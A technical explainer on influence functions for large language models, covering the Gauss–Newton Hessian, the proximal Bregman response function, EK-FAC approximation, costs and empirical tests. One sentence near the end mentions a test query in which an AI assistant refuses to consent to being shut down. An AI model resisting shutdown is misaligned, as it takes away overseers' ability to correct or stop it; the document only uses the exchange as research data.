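# The Gauss–Newton Hessian approximation in influence functions for large language models

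## Why the Gauss–Newton Hessian replaces the true Hessian

Influence functions estimate how a fitted model would change if one of its training examples carried slightly more or less weight. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s as part of robust statistics. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them into machine learning as a way to trace a prediction back to the training examples behind it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) applied them to language models of up to 52 billion parameters.

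The classical formula needs the inverse of the Hessian, H, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss with respect to the parameters. Grosse and colleagues instead used the Gauss–Newton Hessian, G, a part of H that has no negative eigenvalues, and added a small positive constant to each eigenvalue. Because G is also far too large to invert directly, they approximated it with a factorised form, EK-FAC. A score computed this way can be wrong because G differs from H, because EK-FAC differs from G, or because a formula about infinitesimal changes mispredicts the effect of actually retraining the model. These errors are easy to confuse, since a bad score looks the same whichever of them caused it.

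### The influence formula

Write L(z, θ) for the loss on example z at parameters θ, and suppose that training has found the θ* that minimises the average loss over N examples. Now give some example z_m an extra weight ε, so that the objective becomes the average loss plus ε L(z_m, θ). As ε moves away from zero, the minimiser moves too. At a minimiser the gradient is zero, and this stays true for every small ε, so the derivative of that condition with respect to ε is also zero:

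H · dθ*/dε + ∇L(z_m, θ*) = 0, and therefore dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m, θ*).

Usually nobody wants the change in billions of parameters. They want the change in some quantity f that depends on them, and the chain rule supplies it:

I_f(z_m) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m, θ*).

Grosse and colleagues define f as the log-probability that the model gives to a completion after a prompt, and they call the prompt and completion together a query. A positive influence then means that adding z_m to the training data would make the completion more likely. Adding one copy corresponds to ε = 1/N and deleting one to ε = −1/N, so the same score covers both cases with opposite signs. Conventions differ between papers, which often causes confusion. Koh and Liang take f to be the loss on a test example, so a helpful training example gets a negative score. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*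 (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) defines influence as the effect of removing an example, so its formula has no minus sign.

Without H, the score is a dot product of two gradients, which measures whether a small step that lowers the loss on z_m also raises f. The inverse Hessian rescales that step separately in each direction. It shrinks the step where the training loss curves upward steeply, because moving the parameters there would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the data, and enlarges it where the loss is nearly flat. Koh and Liang call this effect the "resistance" of the other training points.

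### Where the formula breaks down

The derivation assumed that the training objective has a unique minimum and that training reached it. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets these conditions, but a language model meets none of them in any useful sense.

The first problem is that the optimum is usually not unique, because a large network can reach the same loss with many different parameter settings. The loss is flat along a direction that joins such settings, so H has a zero eigenvalue and no inverse. "The new optimum after adding z_m" is also conceptually ill-defined, because which optimum the training run finds depends on where it started.

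The derivation also assumes that training has converged to a minimum. Developers often stop early to save money or avoid overfitting, so the gradient at the final parameters isn't zero and the first step of the derivation fails. Away from a minimum, H may also have negative eigenvalues, which correspond to directions in which the loss curves downward. Dividing by a negative eigenvalue reverses the sign of that direction's contribution. The formula tracks the stationary point of a quadratic approximation to the loss, and when H has both positive and negative eigenvalues, that point is a saddle rather than the minimum that training is meant to find.

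Koh and Liang knew about the negative eigenvalues and added a damping constant λ > 0 to every eigenvalue of H. This works if λ is larger than the absolute value of the most negative eigenvalue. A smaller λ can make the problem worse by moving a negative eigenvalue closer to zero, which makes its inverse very large in magnitude.

### Splitting the Hessian in two

Much of the trouble comes from one identifiable part of H. Let ŷ = h(θ, x) be the network's outputs on input x. For a language model these are the logits, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities for the next token. The loss depends on θ only through ŷ, so L(z, θ) = ℓ(ŷ, y), where y is the correct answer. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. One application of the chain rule gives the gradient, Jᵀ∇ℓ. A second differentiation has to act on both factors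 of that product, and after averaging over the training data it gives

H = E[Jᵀ H_y J] + E[Σ_k (∂ℓ/∂ŷ_k) ∇²ŷ_k] = G + R.

Here H_y is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, which is small and easy to write down. The term G contains the curvature of the loss function, mapped to parameter space through J. The residual term R contains the curvature of the network itself, with each output's curvature multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, describes an equivalent way to obtain G, which is to replace the network with its linear approximation around the current parameters, keep the loss function unchanged, and take the Hessian of the result.

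It takes one line to show that G is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. For any direction v in parameter space,

vᵀ G v = E[(Jv)ᵀ H_y (Jv)],

and if the loss is convex in the outputs, then H_y has no negative eigenvalues and every term in the average is at least zero. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, qualifies. If p is the vector of predicted probabilities, then H_y = diag(p) − ppᵀ, and the quantity aᵀH_y a is the variance of the entries of a when p supplies the sampling probabilities. A variance can't be negative.

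G may still have zero eigenvalues, and it will have many if the network has more parameters than data. But every eigenvalue of G + λI is at least λ, so the inverse exists at every stage of training. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) give invertibility as their only reason for using the damped Gauss–Newton Hessian in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*.

The split depends on where the network ends and the loss begins. Martens follows earlier advice to put as much of the computation as possible into the loss, as long as the loss stays convex, because G keeps the loss's curvature exactly and linearises only the network. For a language model, this means counting the softmax as part of the loss, so the network's outputs are the logits.

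### An example with two weights

The difference between H and G can be computed by hand in a small model. Let the output be u = w₁(w₂x₁ + x₂) and the loss ½(u − y)². Both weights currently equal 1, and the only training example is x = (1, 0) with y = 0.

In this example, u = w₁w₂ = 1. The derivatives of u with respect to the two weights are both 1, and H_y = 1, so G = [[1, 1], [1, 1]]. The only nonzero second derivative of u is the mixed one, which equals 1, and the error u − y is also 1. So R = [[0, 1], [1, 0]] and H = G + R = [[1, 2], [2, 1]], which has eigenvalues 3 and −1.

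We now give a small weight to a second example, x = (0, 1) with y = 0. Its output is w₁ = 1, its loss is ½, and its gradient is (1, 0). We take f to be this example's own loss, so a negative influence means the model fits the example better. Training on an example should reduce the loss on it, so the influence should be negative. This is guaranteed for any nonzero gradient g when the curvature matrix is positive definite, because −gᵀ(matrix)⁻¹g is then negative.

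| Matrix in the formula | Eigenvalue along (1, 1) | Eigenvalue along (1, −1) | Change in the added example's own loss, per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 3 | −1 | +0.33 |
| H + 0.1 I | 3.1 | −0.9 | +0.39 |
| H + I | 4 | 0 | no inverse |
| G + 0.1 I | 2.1 | 0.1 | −5.24 |
| G + I | 3 | 1 | −0.67 |

With H, the formula wrongly implies that training on an example makes the model worse at it. A little damping makes the error larger, and λ = 1 makes the damped matrix singular. With G, the sign is correct at both levels of damping.

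The size of the predicted fall, however, depends mostly on λ, a constant that the user chooses. The gradient (1, 0) has equal components along G's two eigenvectors, so the fall predicted with G is ½/(2 + λ) + ½/λ. At λ = 0.1 that is 0.24 + 5.00. The second term is so large because G has no curvature in the direction (1, −1), which leaves λ alone as the divisor.

It also holds only for small weights. There is one training example here, so adding a second at full weight means ε = 1, and a loss of ½ can't fall by 5.24. This error comes from extrapolating the slope too far and has nothing to do with G or H.

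### When the discarded part is small

If R were negligible, G would be nearly equal to H and safer to use. R is an average of error signals times network curvature, so it could be small when either the error signals or the curvature is small.

R is close to zero, first, when a network fits every training example almost perfectly, because every ∂ℓ/∂ŷ_k is then close to zero, however curved the network is. A minimum of the training loss doesn't guarantee this, because it only requires the gradients to average to zero, not each output error to vanish. A small model trained for many passes over a small dataset can come close to such a fit, but a pretrained language model doesn't, because many different words can follow a given passage and the model can't put probability near 1 on all of them.

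A weaker condition allows errors on individual examples as long as they average out. For cross-entropy, the error on logit k is the predicted probability of token k, minus 1 if k was the actual next token. If the model's predicted distribution matches the true one in each context, the expected error there is zero. The curvature ∇²ŷ_k depends on the context but not on which token came next, so the expected contribution to R is also zero. Martens describes H and G as averages of the same second derivatives, with labels drawn from the data for H and from the model's own predictions for G, so H and G are equal when the two distributions match.

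Alternatively, the network could be nearly linear in its parameters, which would make ∇²ŷ_k itself small. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) reviews the approximation and explains that theory predicts this near-linearity for very wide networks with suitable initialisation and small learning rates.

H and G can differ even in networks built from piecewise-linear units, such as the common ReLU. Martens remarks that these networks have no curvature almost everywhere, which would make H and G equal, but Hong and colleagues point out that this overlooks the interaction between layers. The second derivatives of the network's output vanish within a layer, but the mixed derivatives between one layer's weights and another's generally don't. In the two-weight model, R has zeros on its diagonal and ones off it, and the ones produce the negative eigenvalue. In a transformer, the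 architecture behind current language models, even the second derivatives within a layer are generally nonzero, because the later attention and normalisation steps are not piecewise linear.

For a pretrained language model, the second condition seems the most plausible, because pretraining fits the model's predictions to the data over an enormous corpus. But the fit is approximate, presumably worst in rare contexts, and the cancellation is statistical, so some of R remains in any finite sample. Near-linearity is harder to believe. Grosse and colleagues themselves expect influence functions to miss nonlinear events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits inside the network.

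Whether R is small enough to ignore also depends on λ, because the matrix being inverted is H + λI. If the largest eigenvalue of R, in absolute value, is well below λ, replacing H + λI with G + λI barely changes the inverse. Otherwise, R can dominate in the flat directions that the inverse magnifies. Hong and colleagues warn that R can carry useful curvature of either sign, and that the habit of dropping it comes from optimisation, where researchers value G for its stability. An influence score is computed once, without the later steps that let an optimiser correct an earlier error.

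### A question for which G is exact

Bae and colleagues looked for a well-defined quantity whose curvature is G, rather than arguing that G is close to H.

They begin at the parameters θˢ that training actually produced, converged or not, and make two changes to the objective. The first is a penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² on moving away from those parameters. The second replaces the training loss on each example by a Bregman divergence between the new outputs ŷ and the current outputs ŷˢ:

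D(ŷ, ŷˢ) = ℓ(ŷ, y) − ℓ(ŷˢ, y) − ∇ℓ(ŷˢ, y)ᵀ(ŷ − ŷˢ).

This is the loss minus its own tangent at the current outputs. For squared error it comes to half the squared distance between ŷ and ŷˢ. For cross-entropy it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the current predictions to the new ones, and the true label drops out entirely. The effect, as Bae and colleagues note, is like training on the model's own present predictions as targets. The whole objective, for an added example, is

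(1/N) Σᵢ D(h(θ, xᵢ), h(θˢ, xᵢ)) + ε L(z_m, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

The minimiser, as a function of ε, is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It describes how the parameters respond to extra weight on z_m while the model stays close to its current outputs and weights.

This fixes both problems with the classical set-up. At ε = 0, the divergence and the penalty are both nonnegative and equal zero at θˢ, so θˢ is a minimum even if training stopped before converging. The penalty is positive everywhere else, so the minimum is unique.

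Now apply the chain rule to D exactly as before. The second derivative of D with respect to the outputs is H_y, since subtracting a tangent line doesn't alter curvature. Its first derivative is ∇ℓ(ŷ, y) − ∇ℓ(ŷˢ, y), which is zero when ŷ = ŷˢ. That first derivative is the factor multiplying ∇²ŷ_k in the residual term. So at the current weights the residual term is zero for any network, however nonlinear, and what remains is G + λI. Differentiating the minimum condition with respect to ε, as in the classical case, gives

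dθˢ/dε = −(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z_m, θˢ).

The slope of the PBRF at ε = 0 involves G + λI exactly, not as an approximation to H. Error enters only when someone uses that slope for a finite ε or approximates G. In the two-weight model with λ = 0.1, the first weight falls at a rate of 5.24 to fit the new example, and the second rises at a rate of 4.76 to compensate. Their product w₁w₂, which is the output on the old example, therefore falls at a rate of only 0.48.

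This account has become standard. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) cover the PBRF and the Gauss–Newton matrix together in the gradient-based attribution section of their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) use influence scores to control a model's outputs. They also replace H, on the ground that it is singular or indefinite for modern networks, and note that the result is exact for the PBRF.

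In the PBRF, the damping term λ also helps define the target, because it controls how far the parameters can move from θˢ, whereas in the classical formula it looks like a numerical fix. Bae and colleagues liken damping to stopping gradient descent after a limited number of steps from θˢ. More damping makes the linear system easier to solve and keeps the response closer to linear, but it takes the target further from unrestricted retraining. As λ grows very large, the curvature stops mattering and, as Dixon and colleagues observe, the score reduces to plain similarity between gradients. Changing λ can change the ranking of training examples as well as the size of their scores, because it alters how much flat directions count relative to steep ones.

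### Has the question been changed?

An obvious objection is that using the PBRF as the target seems to redefine the question to match what the method computes. People who ask which training data produced a behaviour generally want to know how the model would have turned out without that data. The PBRF instead describes a small, constrained adjustment to a model already trained on the full dataset. If a document mattered because it caused the network to reorganise early in training, there is no obvious way to detect that with an analysis confined to the neighbourhood of the final weights.

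Bae and colleagues reply that the original question has no unique answer for such networks. Retraining without an example gives different results from different starting points. Continuing from the final weights doesn't isolate the example's effect, because much of the change comes from further training on everything else. In the two-weight model, the training loss is zero wherever either weight is zero, but those solutions give completely different results on the second example. Gradient descent from (1, 1) heads towards (0, 0), which removes the loss on the second example without training on it. Bae and colleagues therefore attribute these differences to asking different questions, and use "error" only for the difference between the estimate and the PBRF. They add that common uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't need exact retraining.

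The reply is right about single training runs, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the average effect over many runs with different random seeds is well defined even though no single run reveals it. Hong and colleagues cite work that attributes much of the mismatch with leave-one-out retraining to randomness in initialisation and training, and that reformulates influence to allow for it. So the PBRF gives G a sound mathematical justification, but the retraining question is still meaningful. Grosse and colleagues tested their estimates against the PBRF and explicitly left open how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena they ultimately wanted to understand.

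## How EK-FAC estimates and inverts the matrix in a language model

For a model with 52 billion parameters, G has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. Computing an influence score requires only the product of the inverse and a gradient, called the inverse-Hessian-vector product (IHVP). Grosse and colleagues compute the IHVP once for the query's gradient ∇f, then take its dot product with each training sequence's gradient. Scanning ten million sequences therefore takes one IHVP per query instead of ten million.

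Koh and Liang computed the product with an iterative solver called LiSSA. To find (G + λI)⁻¹v, LiSSA starts from r₀ = v and repeats

r_j = v + (I − α(G̃ + λI)) r_{j−1},

where G̃ is an estimate of G from a small batch of data and α is a scaling constant. After enough steps, αr_j approaches the answer. The solver never has to write G down, since it only multiplies G̃ by a vector, but each such multiplication costs at least as much as computing a gradient. Progress is also slow in flat directions. The constant α has to be small enough to keep the steepest direction stable, and if that direction's eigenvalue is 1,000 times λ, each step removes only about a thousandth of the remaining error in the flattest direction. Cutting the error there to 1% takes about 4,600 steps, and the next query needs all of them again.

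EK-FAC replaces G with a matrix Ĝ that is simple enough to invert directly.

### Estimating G from sampled tokens

The computation begins with an exact identity. At one position in a text, let p be the model's predicted probabilities for the next token. The gradient of log p(y) with respect to the logits is e_y − p, where e_y has a 1 in the place of token y and zeros elsewhere. If we draw y from p itself, the average of (e_y − p)(e_y − p)ᵀ is the covariance matrix of e_y, which is diag(p) − ppᵀ. This is the same H_y that appears in G = E[JᵀH_yJ], so

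G = E[Dθ Dθᵀ], with Dθ = ∇ log p(ŷ | x) and ŷ sampled from the model.

The right-hand side is the Fisher information matrix. Grosse and colleagues call Dθ a pseudo-gradient because its labels come from the model rather than the training data. To compute one, they run a real text through the model, sample a next token at every position, and backpropagate the log-probability of the samples. The real tokens remain the inputs throughout, so the sampled label at one position usually differs from the input at the next. This mismatch is part of the correct procedure for estimating G.

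The loss must also be the sum over tokens, but many training setups use the mean. Dividing the loss by the sequence length T divides its curvature by T but divides the outer product of two gradients by T², so the identity no longer holds.

### True and empirical Fisher

Replacing the sampled tokens with the ones that actually came next would reuse gradients that training code already computes, but it gives a different matrix, called the empirical Fisher. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the model gives one of them probability 0.9. The curvature with respect to that token's logit is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, regardless of the data. The empirical version instead averages the squared prediction error, which gives 0.01 if the favoured token always follows, 0.41 if it follows half the time, and 0.09 only if it follows nine times in ten. The empirical Fisher therefore partly measures how wrong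 the model is. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025), a tutorial with code, suggests that the empirical Fisher's success in some optimisers may come from damping gradient noise rather than from estimating curvature well.

The two matrices agree in expectation when the model's predictions match the data distribution, a condition under which the residual term R also vanishes. The shortcut may therefore suit a well-fitted language model. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used it in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, a study of how models learn grammar. They trained models of 67 million parameters on Wikipedia and ranked the training sentences by their influence on 15 grammatical phenomena. In a preliminary check on one published model and one phenomenon, determiner–noun agreement, they scored 500,000 sentences with both matrices. The rank correlation was 0.998, and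 the two lists of the top 60,000 sentences overlapped by 97%. They kept the empirical version because the study uses only the ranking.

That argument is reasonable for their purpose, but the check was easier than the task because the top 60,000 sentences made up 12% of those in the check and only 2.5% of the 2.4 million in the study. It also doesn't justify using the empirical version where the size of a score matters, such as when Grosse and colleagues interpret an influence of 1 as a rise of 1 in the completion's log-probability.

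### One block per layer

EK-FAC next treats the pseudo-gradients of different layers as uncorrelated. This makes G block-diagonal, with one block for each weight matrix and zeros elsewhere. The approximation therefore ignores how a change in one layer could reinforce or cancel a change in another.

Ignoring the interactions between layers can cause large errors. In the two-weight model, u = w₁(w₂x₁ + x₂), the weights sit in different layers and G = [[1, 1], [1, 1]], so dropping the off-diagonal entries leaves the identity matrix. With λ = 0.1, the exact response to the added example lowered w₁ at a rate of 5.24 and raised w₂ at a rate of 4.76, which offset most of the change in the output on the old example. The block-diagonal version lowers w₁ at a rate of 0.91 and doesn't move w₂. As a result, the predicted effect on the new example is almost six times too small, and the output on the old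 example changes at a rate of 0.91 instead of 0.48. The toy model exaggerates the problem, because a real network has many weights per layer and some compensation can happen within a block. The size of the missing blocks in trained networks has to be measured.

Because the assumption leaves no terms linking the layers, an influence score is the sum of one contribution per layer. Grosse and colleagues use this to see which parts of a network a training sequence affects.

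### Factoring and refitting a block

A single block is still enormous. K-FAC, which Martens and Grosse devised in 2015 for optimisation, shrinks it by using the form of a layer's gradient. If a layer computes s = Wa from an input vector a, then the pseudo-gradient for W is the outer product of Ds, the gradient at the layer's output, with a. Flattened into a vector, this is a ⊗ Ds, where the Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies every entry of the left factor by the whole of the right one. The block is therefore

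E[aaᵀ ⊗ Ds Dsᵀ] ≈ E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[Ds Dsᵀ] = A ⊗ S.

K-FAC replaces the average of a product with the product of two averages, which would be exact if a layer's inputs were independent of its output gradients. It loses information about which inputs and output gradients tend to be large together. For example, suppose a single weight's input is 1 on half of the tokens and 0 on the rest. If the output gradient is ±1 on exactly the tokens where the input is 1, and zero elsewhere, the true entry is ½, but K-FAC gives ½ × ½ = ¼. If the output gradient is instead ±1 only where the input is 0, the weight never receives a gradient and the true entry is 0, but K-FAC still gives ¼.

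EK-FAC, from George and colleagues in 2018, repairs part of this. Write the eigendecompositions as A = Q_AΛ_AQ_Aᵀ and S = Q_SΛ_SQ_Sᵀ. The eigenvectors of A ⊗ S are the columns of Q_A ⊗ Q_S, and its eigenvalues are all the products of one eigenvalue of A with one of S. For a layer with M inputs and P outputs, K-FAC thus derives MP eigenvalues from only M + P numbers. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors, discards those products and measures each eigenvalue directly:

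Λ_ii = E[((Q_A ⊗ Q_S)ᵀDθ)_i²].

This is the average squared size of the pseudo-gradient along each eigenvector. In the one-weight example, it recovers ½ or 0 exactly. *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of several influence methods, reports that it requires one extra pass over the data. But the eigenvectors still come from the independence assumption, and EK-FAC ignores any correlation between the pseudo-gradient's components along different eigenvectors, however much data it uses. Hong and colleagues treat the linearisation of the network, the block structure and the input–gradient assumption as separate approximations, so each one's effect on predictions of retraining can be tested.

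### Damping and inversion

Adding λI to Ĝ adds λ to each eigenvalue and leaves the eigenvectors alone. To apply the damped inverse to a gradient, reshape the gradient into a P × M matrix V, rotate it into the eigenbasis, divide entry by entry, and rotate back:

Q_S [(Q_SᵀVQ_A) ⊘ (Λ + λ)] Q_Aᵀ,

where ⊘ is entrywise division and Λ has the same shape as V. The eigendecompositions are the expensive part, and they happen once per model. After that, an IHVP needs only matrix products.

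Grosse and colleagues set λ separately for each layer, at 0.1 times the mean of that layer's eigenvalues, which adapts the damping to the scale of the layer's gradients. Damping reduces the response by 9% along a direction with the mean eigenvalue, and by a factor of 11 where the eigenvalue is a hundredth of the mean. The response along nearly flat directions therefore depends mostly on λ. Using a different λ for each layer also slightly changes the PBRF that the scores approximate, because the penalty for moving away from the trained weights is stronger in some layers than in others.

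Dai and colleagues kept the factor of 0.1, but the amount of damping can matter a lot. In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried damping constants from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ on a 560-million-parameter model. At 10⁻⁴, their scores were little better than a plain dot product of gradients at retrieving the sources of facts.

### Adapting the method to transformers

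A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token's vector separately. Grosse and colleagues compute influence only through the MLP weights and hold everything else fixed, including attention, embeddings and normalisation. They argue that MLP weights make up most of the parameters and that earlier work located factual knowledge there, but they expect to miss some patterns of influence. Unlike the other choices, this one narrows the question to how the model would respond if only its MLP weights could change, so even a perfect inverse would not capture influence through the other weights.

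Bao and colleagues tested the effect of restricting EK-FAC to MLP weights on a very small transformer, using conjugate gradients (another iterative solver) as the reference. The rank correlation with the reference was 0.61 when EK-FAC covered attention and MLP weights, and 0.52 with MLP weights alone. Attention weights made up 25% of those they analysed and contributed 14.5% of the total influence. They consider the loss from leaving out attention acceptable for large models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also fits MLP layers only, whereas Dai and colleagues include the attention projections.

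A language model applies the same weights at every token position, so a layer's pseudo-gradient for a sequence is a sum of outer products, Σ_t a_t ⊗ Ds_t, but the simple K-FAC derivation covers only a single term. Terms at different positions can be correlated, partly because gradients from later predictions flow back through many earlier positions. The curvature of a sequence of T tokens would be T times that of one token if the terms were independent and T² times if they were identical, which is a 512-fold difference for the 512-token sequences that Grosse and colleagues use. No single correction would work for every direction, because directions tied to grammatical roles may vary almost independently from token to token while those tied to a text's topic persist.

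In a language model, EK-FAC fits A and S as if tokens were independent, then fits the eigenvalues using the full pseudo-gradient, summed over the sequence. Correlations between tokens therefore affect the curvature assigned to each eigenvector but not the eigenvectors' directions. The diagonal entries are unbiased, but the approximation still misses correlations that are badly aligned with the eigenbasis.

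### Storage and computing cost

Consider an MLP layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, ignoring the bias. It has 67 million weights, so its full block of G has about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries, or 9 petabytes at two bytes each. EK-FAC stores the two eigenvector matrices and the refitted eigenvalues:

| Stored item | Size | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Q_A | 4,096 × 4,096 | 17 million |
| Q_S | 16,384 × 16,384 | 268 million |
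| Λ | 16,384 × 4,096 | 67 million |
| Total | | 352 million |

The total is 0.7 gigabytes at the same precision. This is a tiny fraction of the full block but 5.25 times the size of the weights, and most of it comes from the layer's wide side. A square attention projection would need only 3 times the size of its weights.

That overhead was too much for the 52-billion-parameter model, so Grosse and colleagues split A and S into two diagonal blocks each and set the remaining entries to zero. This discards correlations between the two halves of a layer's inputs and between the two halves of its output gradients. In the example layer, the split would cut the stored numbers to about 210 million. On their 810-million-parameter model, scores computed with the split correlated only slightly less well with full EK-FAC scores.

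In return for the fitting cost, queries become cheap. Bao and colleagues timed the methods on their small transformer, scoring 500 training examples for each query:

| Method | Fitting, once | Each query | Ten queries in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA | none | 1.25 hours | 12.5 hours |
| Conjugate gradients | none | 15 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| EK-FAC | 1.17 hours | 3.6 seconds | 1.2 hours |

EK-FAC takes less total time than LiSSA from the first query and less than conjugate gradients from the fifth. But the iterative solvers make none of EK-FAC's independence assumptions, so more steps bring them closer to the true damped inverse, whereas extra computation stops improving EK-FAC once its averages have settled. Barez and colleagues describe ASTRA, a 2025 method that runs an iterative solver with EK-FAC as a preconditioner, a rough inverse that evens out steep and flat directions. ASTRA needs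 less tuning than the solver alone.

Once the IHVP is fast to compute, the training gradients are the bottleneck. Computing them for a whole pretraining corpus takes as much computation as pretraining did, and a naive search would repeat it for every query. Grosse and colleagues either limit the search to the 10,000 sequences that overlap most with the query in distinctive words, which misses abstract connections, or process many queries together. To process them together, they compress each query's IHVP to a rank-32 matrix per layer, which has about 1% as many numbers to store in the example layer. Hundreds of queries then fit in memory, so they can compute each training gradient once, use it to score all of the queries, and discard it. The compression caused negligible error in the scores.

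### Fine-tuned models and stored gradients

Grosse and colleagues studied only pretrained models, although people mostly use fine-tuned ones. Bao and colleagues connect the two stages by assuming that fine-tuning includes a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights. Counting a pretraining example more heavily shifts the pretrained weights, and the penalty makes the fine-tuned weights shift too. The resulting score contains two inverses, one for the curvature of each stage, and Bao and colleagues fit separate EK-FAC factors for each. Fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. In support of the assumption, they found that fine-tuning moved the weights of two public models by at most 8% of their norm. That small change doesn't show that the fine-tuned weights would respond to a shift in the pretrained weights as the penalty implies.

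Other work stores training gradients so that later queries can reuse them. Grosse and colleagues had ruled this out because loading full gradients from disk is slower than recomputing them. They also doubted that low-dimensional projections would work, since multiplying by the inverse makes most directions roughly equally important. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) provides an open-source library that can store gradients on disk, with or without projection. It also supports fine-tuning through small adapter matrices, where only the adapter's gradients need storing.

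Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, compress much further. They rotate each training gradient into the EK-FAC eigenbasis, rescale it by the square root of the damped inverse, and keep the coordinates with the largest eigenvalues. They then use principal component analysis to capture correlations that EK-FAC leaves out and reduce the number of coordinates again. They store only the sign of each remaining coordinate, with one scale factor per weight matrix. For a 32-billion-parameter model, each example takes 115.6 kilobytes instead of 62.4 gigabytes, so ten million examples would fit in about 1.2 terabytes. At this model size, they judged the compressed scores by how closely the rankings matched EK-FAC's, and agreement was still improving at the largest storage budget they tried.

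## Tests against the proximal response and exact curvature

Comparing compressed scores with EK-FAC's is useful only if EK-FAC's scores are accurate. Researchers can check EK-FAC's scores against what the formula is meant to produce, either the PBRF or the exact product of the damped inverse curvature matrix and a gradient. This check isolates errors in the calculation, but it can't show that an accurate calculation would predict the results of retraining.

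### Why influence estimates and retraining disagree

Bae and colleagues investigated the disagreement between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining by building a series of networks that leads from one to the other. They trained a network for K epochs (passes over the data) to reach θˢ and picked 20 random training examples. For each example, they produced six networks that account for its removal:

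1. Retrain from the original initialisation without the example, for K + K/2 epochs.
2. Continue from θˢ without the example, for K/2 epochs.
3. Do the same with a penalty on moving away from θˢ.
4. Also replace the training loss with the Bregman divergence, which gives the PBRF.
5. Replace the PBRF's objective with a local approximation, whose exact minimum is the influence formula with G + λI.
6. Estimate that minimum with LiSSA.

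Each network in this list differs from the next in one respect, so the distance between them measures one source of disagreement. Bae and colleagues measured this distance as the average Euclidean distance between the two networks' outputs on the training data. The table gives their results for a network with two hidden layers trained on FashionMNIST (small images of clothing) and a two-layer transformer trained on the Penn Treebank (English text).

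| Source of disagreement | Networks compared | Image network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | 1 and 2 | 2.968 | 57.9 |
| Proximity gap | 2 and 3 | 0.385 | 30.8 |
| Non-convergence gap | 3 and 4 | 0.408 | 61.7 |
| Linearisation error | 4 and 5 | 0.000 | 5.0 |
| Solver error | 5 and 6 | 0.007 | 3.3 |

The warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps, which together separate retraining from the PBRF, dominate here and in most of the other networks. There are exceptions, such as a convolutional network on handwritten digits (MNIST) whose proximity gap was smaller than its solver error. For logistic regression, where the classical assumptions hold, all five distances round to zero.

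The transformer, the only language model in the study, fits the pattern least well. Linearisation and solver error make up about 5% of its total, compared with 0.2% for the image network, and its linearisation error is about a sixth of its proximity gap.

Small distances are weak evidence of accuracy. The objective holds the network in place, so removing one example out of thousands barely changes it, and an estimate of no change would also be close to the PBRF. Correlations are more informative because they show whether the method distinguishes between examples. For a two-hidden-layer network on MNIST, the predicted changes in test loss had a correlation of 0.98 with the PBRF, 0.22 with continued training and −0.55 with retraining from the start. For LeNet, a small convolutional network, the correlation with the PBRF was 0.93 but the rank correlation was only 0.52, which suggests that a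 few large changes accounted for much of the agreement. These figures are rough because they come from 20 deletions, and Bae and colleagues report no correlations for the transformer.

A further experiment supports their claim that continued training mostly measures the effect of training for longer. They continued training from θˢ twice, with and without the example, and took the difference between the results. This raised the correlation with influence estimates from 0.44 to 0.92 on Energy, a regression dataset, and from 0.05 to 0.69 on FashionMNIST.

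Bae and colleagues also repeated part of the study with H in place of G. The rank correlation with the PBRF fell on all four datasets, with the largest drop from 0.94 to 0.71. This comparison favours G because the slope of the PBRF contains G. On the two regression datasets, the estimates made with H agreed better with continued training, at 0.24 and 0.44, against 0.09 for G on both. Those differences are too uncertain to settle which matrix better predicts retraining, but they show why agreement with the PBRF can't settle it either.

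In a network trained on MNIST, more damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. Removing a larger share of the training data sharply increased the linearisation error, so influence estimates that are accurate for single examples may not be accurate for large groups.

### Testing EK-FAC against the PBRF

Bae and colleagues used LiSSA throughout, so their results don't test EK-FAC. Grosse and colleagues were the first to test influence scores computed with EK-FAC. They trained networks with two hidden layers on regression datasets, MNIST and FashionMNIST, and a 20-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They took the loss on a test example as f, estimated the influence of 500 random training examples on it, and correlated the estimates with the PBRF, which they found by running the Adam optimiser to convergence. They averaged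 the correlations over 10 test examples.

The test was repeated on an 810-million-parameter language model with five queries, including an exchange in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down.

On every task, influence estimates from EK-FAC and LiSSA correlated about equally well with the PBRF, and both did better than the dot product of gradients, which is equivalent to replacing G with the identity matrix. EK-FAC was also orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA when computing influences for several measurements. For the language model, the training sequences EK-FAC ranked highest shared words with the query, while those the dot product ranked highest had no noticeable connection to it.

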